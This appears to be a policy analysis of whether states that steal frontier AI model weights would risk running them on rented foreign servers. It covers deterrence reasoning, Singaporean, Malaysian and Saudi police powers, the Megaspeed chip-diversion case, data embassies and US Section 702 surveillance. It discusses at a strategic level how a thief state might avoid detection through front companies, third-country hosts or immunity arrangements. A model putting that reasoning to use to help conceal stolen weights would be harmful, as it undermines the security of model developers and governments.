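# Counterintelligence risks of running stolen AI models on foreign servers

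## Stolen weights, foreign servers and the case for deterrence

A state that steals an advanced AI model from its developer still needs computers powerful enough to run it, and some of the best are for rent in other countries. If it rents them, it runs the model on machines that someone else controls. The counterintelligence risk is that another state's intelligence service discovers or exploits the operation through those machines. The local government may take an interest in what runs on them, and so may the intelligence service of the country the model was stolen from, or another thief.

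The argument for deterrence is that states will keep stolen models off foreign servers, and may even hesitate to steal them, because they fear that someone will monitor the copy, shut it down or take it. This is plausible but largely untested. Most published evidence concerns companies that rent computing power for lawful work, and applying it to stolen models requires an inference at nearly every step.

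### What the thief has and what it still needs

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs.

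Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, but a rival who wants to reproduce a model's weights still has to pay for the data, research and computing. According to RAND, a thief who has copied the weights needs only the model's architecture and compute for inference. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together. Developers find it harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights. Compute means chips and time on them.

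Inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs, costs little per answer. RAND estimated the cost for GPT-4 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or less than five dollars for about 750,000 words. But a state that stole a model would want to run many copies at once for hacking, research or reading intercepted messages, so the number of chips it had would matter a great deal. Without chips, it couldn't use the model at all.

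Someone using a stolen model can be far from the chips that run it. Once the weights are loaded onto a server, the user sends text over a network and gets text back, as with any chatbot. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), Noah Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, writes that customers can use rented chips from anywhere in the world without ever touching them. Tan says physical possession still matters for uses such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, but rented chips are more than sufficient for intelligence analysis and for training frontier models.

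A foreign government that only wanted answers from an American model could try to buy access through a front company. The reason to steal the weights is to use the model without restrictions and without the developer watching. If the thief rents a server, however, the server's operator can watch instead, and the thief will have chosen that operator partly for reasons other than discretion.

### The public record of theft

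As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, and news reports since then have not revealed a confirmed theft from a leading developer. The record does include a few related events.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly onto the internet. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Running a publicly leaked model in a foreign data center reveals very little, because everybody has the file. But if a state has stolen a model secretly, running it there could reveal that the state has it.

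The closest thing to a theft in the past year was a pair of linked intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian firm that runs models for other businesses. According to the company's updated notice, as summarised in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), the intruders reached billing records and, for a small number of customers, secret keys, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data, while *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only "datasets and other AI-related data". The intruders were criminals who wanted access tokens to resell, and unfinished customer models are not close to being frontier systems. But the second intrusion came through another cloud company, which hosted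 Fireworks' development machines, so the customers' exposure depended in part on a firm that many of them had probably never dealt with.

Distillation is different from stealing weights, although press coverage often calls it theft too. A company distils a rival's model by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The copier ends up with its own set of weights, and the new model resembles the original only in behaviour. A state running a distilled model on a foreign server therefore has much less to hide than one running the original file.

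The lack of confirmed thefts is a poor guide to how hard theft would be. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026 on security reviews that placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives a similar account but places both below level 3. A company at that level can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. In August, however, the company had said that its current safeguards did not cover state attackers with previously unknown exploits, and that no frontier developer met that standard. A successful thief would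 also have good reason to keep quiet, and a victim might not know of its loss or might prefer not to announce it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred, but it means that nobody outside the intelligence services has been able to observe where a state would run a stolen model.

### Four parties and four places

The problem involves four parties. The thief state holds the stolen weights, directly or through an agency or company it directs. The victim state is the country whose developer lost them, which in most of the literature is the United States. The host state is the country where the rented servers are located, and the operator is the company that runs the data center or rents out its chips. The host and operator can have different nationalities. For example, if a company directed by the thief state rents chips in Malaysia from a firm headquartered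 in Singapore to run a model stolen from a California developer, Malaysia is the host state, the operator is Singaporean, and the victim state is the United States. Each of these three governments has a different kind of leverage over the servers.

The thief can choose among four kinds of place.

| Where the copy runs | Who runs the machines | Governments with legal power over the operator |
|---|---|---|
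| Government servers at home | The thief state | The thief state |
| Servers abroad that the thief's own companies own | A company from the thief state | The host state and the thief state |
| Servers of a third-country operator | A foreign company | The host state, and the operator's home state if that is another country |
| Servers of an operator from the victim state | A company from the victim state | The victim state, and the host state if the servers stand abroad |

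These categories can overlap in practice. A company may own its servers and still be a tenant. Tan describes a fast-growing co-location business in Southeast Asia, in which a facility leases out space, power and cooling for other firms' machines. The thief's company would then control the chips, while the facility's operator controlled physical access and electricity. A data center in Southeast Asia may also have a US operator, since the big US cloud companies have put more than $21 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, by Tan's count. A thief that wanted to avoid US companies would have to check who owned the building as well as where it was.

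The table covers only legal power. Hackers and spies can target any of the four, including government servers at home. The rows differ in how many people outside the thief's control can get to the machines without breaking in.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for deterrence needs all of the following.

1. Outsiders can reach the servers. The host state, the victim state or another thief has some way, by legal order or by intrusion, to see, copy or stop what runs there.
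2. Someone who looked would recognise the stolen model and connect it to the thief state.
3. The thief would then lose something it values, for instance its secrecy, its use of the model or its lead over states that lack one.
4. That expected loss exceeds what the thief gains by renting.
5. The thief has a tolerable alternative, such as running the model more slowly on its own servers at home.

A little notation makes the dependence between the premises easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that an outsider reaches the servers, *q* the chance that an outsider who does so recognises the model and traces it to the thief, *L* the thief's loss if that happens, and *G* the gain from renting over the thief's best alternative. A thief that calculates will stay off foreign servers when

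*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one half and *q* is two fifths. Their product is one fifth, so the loss must be more than five times the gain to deter the thief. Because the probabilities of access and recognition multiply, the argument can fail even if each premise looks fairly likely on its own.

*CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting models in rented hardware, describes the risk to lawful AI companies that rent chips. They keep control of their software but give up physical control of the machines, which exposes the weights to the infrastructure's operators and to hostile customers on neighbouring hardware. Running a model exposes the weights more than training it does. Weights change constantly during training, but those of a model in service stay unchanged in the chips' memory for long periods, so an intruder can observe the same data repeatedly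 and piece together partial captures. We can infer that a state running a stolen model on rented chips faces the same risk, because the hardware works the same way whoever loaded the file. The state might take stronger precautions than a company would, but it could not go to the police if someone copied the weights.

Finding the right server is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) addresses the related problem of how states could check that others keep a treaty on AI. It calls monitoring inference difficult, because inspectors would have to watch every running copy, and suggests confining the weights to a few physical locations from the start. A theft breaks that confinement. A victim state looking for a stolen model has an easier task in one respect, since finding a single copy would be enough to expose the thief. But it would have to know which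 of the world's data centers to search, and a general ability to get into servers helps less as more computing capacity becomes available to rent.

Some losses do not depend on the outsider recognizing the model. A criminal who breaks into a hosting company and copies whatever looks valuable can rob the thief state without knowing whose model it was, so *q* drops out of the product for that kind of outsider. The Fireworks intruders wanted tokens to resell and reached customers' unfinished weights, which shows how this could happen. The thief's questions to the model are exposed too, and they may be more sensitive than the model, since they would reveal what an intelligence service or weapons laboratory was working on. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts, the text users send to a model, from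 three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to such hosts, responded by removing 125 of its connections from the list it offers to customers who want no data kept. The premises therefore have to be worked through separately for each outsider, with a different loss each time, and the results added up.

Deterrence depends on what the thief believes, so all these quantities have to be the thief's own estimates. An intelligence service that secretly reads everything on a rented server may do the thief great harm, but it deters nobody until people find out about it. The simple argument therefore leaves out a choice the victim state has to make. It can publicize its ability to read foreign servers to scare thieves away from them, or keep that ability secret and hope that thieves use them.

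The fifth premise is the most problematic because the thieves that are easiest to deter from renting foreign servers also lose the least by not renting. *G* measures the advantage of renting over the next best option. A thief with plenty of good chips at home has a small *G*, so exposure may well deter it from renting, but it can still run the stolen model at home. A thief with very few chips has a large *G* and will accept far more exposure before it gives up renting. Exposure deters the theft itself only if the thief is both short of chips and too frightened to rent them, and fewer states will meet both conditions than will meet either one.

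Thieves can also use the many models whose weights developers publish for anyone to download. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best of these on prominent tests. A state can run a downloaded model on rented servers, risking little beyond the exposure of its questions, and keep the stolen model at home for the work that needs it. A state with a moderate number of chips gives up little by doing this instead of running the stolen model abroad. Moving the stolen model to a foreign server would gain it only that model's advantage over a free one.

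### Where Chinese companies rent, and why

No one appears to have published this argument about stolen weights. The nearest published reasoning is a remark by Tan about ordinary rental. When Tan wrote, in May 2026, US law allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced US-designed chips in data centers in third countries or in the United States. (The remote access rule, a US interim final rule of November 2026, has since required licences for data centers that serve large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.) Tan finds solid evidence of rental in third countries, above all in Southeast Asia. He thinks companies probably rent chips inside the United States too, but there is much less information about it. In his view, companies prefer third countries "most likely" because they expect American agencies to find spying on them easier,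 in law and in practice, on American soil.

Tan presents this as a conjecture about motive, and other motives would produce the same pattern. Companies might go where capacity is cheap and available, or they might fear that a US operator would one day have to cut them off. The pattern is also less certain than it looks, because journalists have documented one of the two practices, while the other leaves few public traces.

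If Tan is right that the prospect of American surveillance influenced where these companies did their work, even though the work was lawful, the deterrence argument gains some support. A state with a stolen American model has far more to hide and should be even warier of servers inside the United States. It would presumably also be warier of servers that US operators run elsewhere, although Tan's remark concerns location and does not settle that case.

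But the same reasoning counts against deterrence if the thief considers a third country. On Tan's account, companies go to third countries to get further from American intelligence collection, which makes them the safer choice among rented servers. The companies also chose to go there over using the chips they could get at home. So for lawful work, whatever exposure they expected in Southeast Asia did not outweigh the value of the hardware. For a stolen model, the answer depends on how much larger the loss from exposure would be, which Tan's evidence does not show.

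Two further points in his article weaken the idea that exposure to surveillance deters Chinese firms. Tan expects that if Washington restricted only the foreign data centers, these firms would consider renting inside the United States instead. If so, they weigh surveillance against other drawbacks and will accept even the most exposed location once the better one is gone. He also notes that cloud operators generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they are technically able to. The US government can require American operators to hand over intelligence on foreigners abroad. Tan counts the resulting insight into Chinese AI development as a possible reason to leave the rental market open, and a government that values this insight has some reason not to scare customers away.

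### Stolen models in scenario writing

Writers who consider the theft of model weights have mostly ignored where the stolen copy would run. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a US developer pauses work on a very powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build even stronger systems. The paper concludes that the US government would then have few options, since nobody can "unrelease" weights, and that it should put most of its effort into prevention. It does not discuss the thief's servers, although the strength of its conclusion depends on where they are. If the thief had to rent servers abroad, the United States could try to find them and press the host state or the operator to switch them off. That option would not exist, and the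 paper's pessimism would stand, if the thief had enough chips at home.

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast of a race between the United States and China, specifies where the stolen copy goes. China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best American model, in February 2027 and takes them back to China. The country is constantly short of chips. In mid-2026 it has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, some of it smuggled and some of it old. But the government has been concentrating its chips at one enormous site, which by the time of the theft holds 40 percent of the country's AI computing power and is air-gapped, with no outside network connections. The American president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, but they do no serious immediate damage. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a similar Chinese theft of Agent-2, which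 succeeds but is "not subtle".

The story is evidence only of what its writers found natural, which was that a major power would run its stolen model at home, even with too few chips, and would gain protection from the victim's retaliation by doing so. That fits the premise that there is a tolerable alternative to foreign servers, at least for China. The story never mentions renting servers abroad, although Chinese companies were doing so on a large scale by the time Tan wrote.

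In *AI 2027*, Russia also tries to steal the same model but fails. Its spies routinely take algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these are of little use to Russia because it has no notable AI project of its own. If Russia had obtained the weights, it would have had a much stronger reason than China to look for servers abroad, and far fewer alternatives if it found the risk too great.

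## What the host government can demand, seize and shut off

The host state has the simplest route to a rented server because the machine is on its territory, within physical reach of its police. The risk to a thief depends on what the law allows, whether the government wants to use it, and whether its officers could make sense of the machine once they had it. Malaysia and Singapore already host foreign customers on a large scale or supply the firms that do, and Saudi Arabia is trying to join them. The law in all three countries gives a thief little protection, but whether their governments would use it is much less certain.

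### Police powers over a data center

Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, reproduced in Lawplayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 PART 4*, lets a police officer of the rank of sergeant or above order whoever holds data to produce it if the officer considers it "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. The officer does not need a judge's permission, and the order applies despite any other law on access to the data. A server operator could have to hand over, at its own expense, its customer's contract, payment records and connection logs, along with any files it could access.

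According to Lawplayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 39*, the Singapore police can inspect a computer's operation, search it and copy what they find. They can also change the passwords to lock everyone else out, or order people to stop using it. They need reasonable cause to suspect a link between the computer and an "arrestable offence", which Singapore Statutes Online's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010* defines as one for which the police may ordinarily arrest someone without a warrant.

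If the data is encrypted, the Public Prosecutor can authorise the police to demand the means of decrypting it (Lawplayer, *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 40*). Refusing carries up to three years in prison, or up to ten if the data contains evidence of certain serious offences, including some against national security. A company that obstructs a section 39 search faces a fine of at most 10,000 Singapore dollars, a tiny sum for a data center operator. But the employees who would have to carry out the obstruction can go to prison for six months.

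None of these three sections requires the police to tell the customer. A thief would notice if the police locked it out, but might never learn that the operator had handed over a copy of its files. Removing the machines is harder to hide because the customer's service would stop. The police also have to make and sign a list of what they seize, as the headings of Singapore Statutes Online's *1955 Criminal Procedure Code of Singapore (as amended)* (2018) show.

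Section 39 also covers computers outside Singapore if the police gain access lawfully, for example with the help of someone who runs the machine. If a Singaporean firm rents out chips in Malaysia, the police in Singapore may be able to access them through the firm's staff without involving Malaysia. A thief that chose Malaysia for its tolerant government would still have to worry about the operator's home state.

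The *Malaysia Criminal Procedure Code Amendment no. 2 2012* (Laws of Malaysia, 2012) lets any officer ranked inspector or above who is conducting a search obtain access to computerized data, including passwords and decryption codes. The next section of the act lets the Public Prosecutor authorise the interception of communications, but whether this power covers a company that rents out chips is less clear. UNODC's *Electronic Evidence Fiche* (2022), a United Nations summary of Malaysian law, quotes a definition of communications service providers as those who provide services for transmitting or receiving communications, and a lawyer could argue that running a model is something else. That argument might not help much in practice. Telenor's *Authority Request Legal Overview* (2017), the Norwegian telecoms group's description of what governments can ask of it, warns that officials can read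 such powers widely and require operators to assist intelligence agencies as well as the police.

Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 allows the authorities to confiscate equipment and software used in a cybercrime. They can also close the place that provided the service, temporarily or permanently, if its owner knew of the crime. Prosecutors, rather than judges, issue search warrants, and the communications regulator must give investigators technical help. The law does not require anyone to notify a customer.

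The police can use all these powers only to investigate a suspected offence, and running a stolen model may not be one. The break-in happened in another country, and theft laws are a poor fit for copied files because the owner still has the original. But a thief that rents through a front company will probably have to lie about who the customer is, and that lie may itself be an offence. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud by false representation in buying servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The offences carry up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports a further charge in November 2026 over purchases of 917 servers. If the police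 treated a false statement to a cloud company in the same way, they could get into the thief's servers without knowing about the stolen model.

Governments also have powers that do not depend on a crime. Singapore's minister can give directions to telecom operators and keep them confidential if disclosure would be against the public interest, according to CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law. An operator could ask a court to review a direction, but only on narrow grounds such as illegality or irrationality. These directions apply to telecom companies, not data centers, but the thief's questions and the model's answers have to travel over a telecom network. A host's intelligence service may also act without any legal process.

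### Requests from other governments

A victim state can ask the host to use its powers through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which prosecutors in one country obtain evidence from another. The US Department of Justice, for example, would send a written request describing the crime and the evidence it wanted. The host's attorney general would check the request against local law. If it passed, local police or courts would collect the evidence under their own rules and send it to the department.

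Under Malaysia's Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act 2002 and Singapore's 2000 Act of the same name, the host must refuse a foreign request for assistance if the conduct would not have been a crime in the host country or if the offence is political. It may also refuse a request in order to protect its own public interest. A reluctant host could use any of these grounds. Espionage is a traditional example of a political offence, and a foreign state's theft of a model for its intelligence service looks much like espionage.

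The procedure is also slow. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), by a panel that President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks, estimated that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Requests from the United States to other countries may be quicker. But a stolen model's lead over free ones may last less than a year, so a ten-month delay could use up most of it.

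A victim making a request would also have to tell foreign officials that it had lost a model, and probably give them some idea of how it knew where the copy was. If the host government was friendly with the thief, the thief might hear of the request before the police acted on it. The victim might reasonably prefer to approach a trusted police force informally, or not to approach anyone.

### The Megaspeed investigations

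The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best recent example of a host dealing with an AI company under suspicion. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Megaspeed rents Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American officials suspect it of breaching US export controls by diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

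The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when they bought servers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs maintains that no foreign government had asked for this investigation, and that Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when US officials came to inspect the company. So for four months two friendly governments were investigating the same firm, and at least one of them did not know about the other's inquiry.

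The inspection went smoothly. According to the American statement, agents carried out the on-site check with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Singaporean account calls the check "voluntary". Foreign inspectors have no power to force entry to a building in Singapore, so the visit depended on the company's consent or on the local police. On the same day, the Singaporean police also questioned Huang and impounded her passport.

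The case then slowed down because the servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police needed records from other countries to find out where they had ended up. In July 2025 the police asked the United States for help getting information from Supermicro, an American server maker, and they have repeated the request several times since September 2025. The ministry complained that by November 2026 they had received little. The police had concluded in February 2026 that they could not prove Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The investigation of the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

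Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology in the year to June 2025. On 10 November 2026, after Huang's ties to Nvidia's chief executive had put Megaspeed in the news, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*). Three days later, his ministry announced that it was checking with Customs whether the companies had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*). Two days after that, the home minister said that the police had been investigating since April 2025 (AsiaOne, 2026, *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?*). He was referring to the general allegation that Malaysia was a transit point for diverted chips, so the ministers did not necessarily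 contradict each other. But nothing in their statements suggests that Malaysia looked closely at Speedmatrix before the scandal.

The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Singapore's prime minister responded that his country's inquiry would continue but cover only breaches of Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

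The hosts were only one cause of delay. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) summarises American press reports that the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry stalled after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments deny that it stalled. According to Tang, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back restrictions to avoid a quarrel with China.

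The slow pace of the Megaspeed case would reassure a state with a stolen model. Nearly two years after Singapore opened its inquiry, it had not announced charges against the company, and a thief with that much time could have got most of what it wanted from the model. The police's quick access to the company's staff would worry that state. Within hours of the American visit, they had brought in the chief executive and taken her passport, though they suspected only false paperwork.

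The investigators were looking for chips, however, which are much easier to trace than weights because they pass through customs and can be counted. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors. Weights can't be counted this way, because their owner can copy or delete them from another country. The official accounts from Washington, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur do not mention anyone examining what Megaspeed's customers were running. The case therefore shows that a host will question a company and check its machines, but it is no evidence that a host would examine what runs on them. A government might also move much faster if it believed a stolen frontier model was running on its territory than if it suspected a false customs form.

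### Why a host might not look

Malaysia and Singapore both say they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. They expect companies to take such controls into account, but they investigate breaches of their own laws. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysian rules do not require data centers to disclose their end users, and companies need no permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025, they have needed one to re-export high-performance American chips. That permit rule would not apply to someone who brought in stolen weights over the internet without moving any chips.

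The government also has a lot of money at stake. Teoh reports that data centers accounted for 43.9 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, or 95.8 billion ringgit. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. If the Malaysian police started opening Chinese customers' servers on weak evidence, many of them would presumably leave. The ministry visits data centers as part of its routine monitoring, and had visited some where Speedmatrix was a tenant. When Megaspeed later cited ministry inspections as evidence that it had done nothing wrong, the ministry explained that a visit was not a clearance.

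A host government that is politically close to the thief might go further and protect it by refusing foreign requests or warning it about them. But political ties protect the thief better against a shutdown than against copying. A friendly government would still want a frontier model, and the thief could hardly complain in public if its host copied the stolen one. A thief that chose its host for discretion might therefore have picked the government best able to copy the model secretly.

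Malaysia's dependence on American chips creates the opposite pressure. In the week after the scandal broke, YTL Power, whose data center business is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost an eighth of its market value. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stopped, and one said no lender would finance a company under American investigation. The remote access rule followed on 16 November. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

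Malaysia reacted quickly. On 18 November its trade minister promised to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington had communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments with the help of customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Only nine days earlier the trade minister had said there was no investigation into Speedmatrix. A thief that rents servers for a year or more has to guess what the host government will tolerate throughout the lease, which may depend on a scandal unrelated to the thief.

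### What the police could read

Stopping a stolen model is much easier than recovering its weights or the thief's questions. The police can order the operator to cut the power, or do it themselves, without knowing anything about AI. To recover the data, they need the machine in a readable state, and whatever is in the chips' working memory disappears when the power goes off. The copy in storage may be encrypted, and the operator can be forced to hand over only what it has. The person with the key may be in the thief state, where the threat of a Singaporean prison sentence would deter them little.

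How much a hosting company can give the police depends on the kind of rental. According to the Malaysian trade ministry, Speedmatrix brought its own servers into other companies' buildings. The building's owner could have let the police in and shown them the right rack, but would not normally have had the passwords. A cloud company that owns the chips and manages their software could help much more. Few police forces are likely to have much experience examining large clusters of AI chips, so a host government that was serious about investigating might well ask for foreign experts. Many of those experts work in the United States, and their involvement would be the worst outcome for a thief who had stolen an American model.

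In the notation of the deterrence argument, *p* was the chance that an outsider reaches the servers. For the host, *p* is the product of three chances: that the police have legal grounds, that the government then wants to act, and that its officers succeed. If, for illustration, these are 90, 20 and 50 percent, the host has a 9 percent chance of reading the server and an 18 percent chance of shutting it down, since shutting it down takes no technical skill. Perfect laws would raise the chance of reading the server only to 10 percent, but American pressure that raised the government's willingness from 20 to 60 percent would raise it to 27 percent. A thief choosing a host, and a victim trying to deter the thief, should therefore pay more attention to the host's politics than to its laws.

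### Data embassies

A thief state might try to negotiate immunity for its servers, so that the host has no legal power over them. The precedent is the data embassy, a set of servers that one state keeps in another under an agreement that gives them protections similar to an embassy's. Estonia keeps important state registers only in digital form and wanted copies that would survive an invasion or a severe cyberattack. Under an agreement signed in 2017, it keeps them in a data center belonging to the government of Luxembourg. Luxembourg's police cannot enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and the premises are exempt from search and requisition. The two governments needed a special agreement because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects the premises of a diplomatic mission, and a server room may not count as one. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in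 2021.

Gulf states have since tried to turn the idea into a business. A 2018 Bahraini decree allows the law of a foreign customer's own country to govern data the customer keeps in Bahrain. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would go further. In one type of hub, a foreign government would have a data center for its own use, with privileges and immunities agreed with Riyadh. In another, a private company would host customers under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved. The Saudi draft is more relevant than Estonia's arrangement to a state with a stolen model and too few chips, because it is meant for large-scale AI computing rather than the safe storage of archives.

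A state cannot claim this protection in secret, since the host has to know whose servers it is protecting. The ordinary immunity for state property used for government purposes has the same limit, because a state hiding behind a front company would have to reveal itself to claim it. But the state does not have to declare what it runs on the servers. Embassies have long housed intelligence officers under diplomatic titles, and host governments know this but cannot search the building. A data embassy could similarly serve its official purpose while running a stolen model on some of its machines. Even if the host suspected this, its police would have no right to inspect them.

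For most thieves, the drawbacks of this arrangement would outweigh its protection. The immunity binds only the host, so the victim state's hackers and spies could still target the site, and they could learn where to look from a public agreement. Anything they found there would plainly belong to the thief state. Police can search a front company's server in an ordinary data center, but the thief may be able to deny any connection to it.

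The thief would also have to fill the building with chips. The best chips are American, and a state that the United States treats as an adversary would need American permission to get them legally, whatever immunity its host had promised. A data embassy would suit a thief that was on good terms with both the United States and the host, and that neither yet had much reason to suspect.

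## How the victim state could get access

The victim state has no police in the host country, but it can spy on the server from outside, ask an intelligence service in the host state for help, or order a company under its own jurisdiction to hand over data. The United States is the natural example because most leading AI developers are American and much of its surveillance law is public. It can put far more pressure on an American company than on a foreign one, so its chances of getting access depend heavily on which server operator the thief has chosen.

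### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the compelled help of communications and cloud companies. Congress passed it in 2008 and let it lapse in June 2026, but the agencies can keep using it until March 2027. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that a special court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time but does not review individual targets. The government then sends directives to the companies. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners this way each year.

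A target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States, and the purpose must be to gather foreign intelligence. That includes information about the secret activities of foreign intelligence services, so an officer who queried a stolen model from his own capital would clearly qualify. The agencies cannot target anyone inside the United States, and if the thief rented servers through a front company there, they would need an individual court order to monitor the company. Since 2024 they have also been unable to collect messages that merely mention a target. They therefore need to know an account the thief uses, and cannot search passing traffic for signs of a stolen model.

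The law has long covered companies that rent out computing power to the public, but it was less clear whether it covered companies that house other people's machines. In a case that is still largely secret, the surveillance court ruled that one type of company fell outside the definition of a provider, and the appeal court agreed. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, notes that the New York Times identified the company as a data center for cloud computing. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It made exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

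The Senate intelligence committee wrote in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that it intended the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, and that the government planned to use it on an "extremely small" number of firms. The Brennan Center replied that the wording was deliberately much broader than the problem. This dispute matters a great deal to Americans worried about their privacy, but if the New York Times was right, Congress had data centers in mind, so the outcome would matter very little to a thief renting space in one.

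Congress then failed to agree on renewing Section 702, which was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Lawmakers extended it by ten days, and on 30 April they extended it again to 12 June (Washington Times, 2026; U.S. Congress, 2026), when its automatic repeal took effect. Court orders and directives already in force stay valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center dates the court's last approval to 17 March 2026, which gives the agencies until March 2027. Companies might stop cooperating before then, but the government can ask the court to force them. The court upheld its power to do so after an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008.

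In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the section before the new Congress met, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. They planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed any renewal without major reforms. One reform bill would also narrow the definition of a provider, which could put some data centers out of reach again.

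Unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target starting in March 2027. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the place they want to watch. They could probably show this if they already knew which server the thief was renting. It would be much harder if they were still looking for the server, because the court would want the kind of evidence they hoped the surveillance would produce. The attorney general can approve some surveillance without a court order, such as surveillance of property that a foreign power "openly and exclusively" controls, but a server rented through a front company would not qualify.

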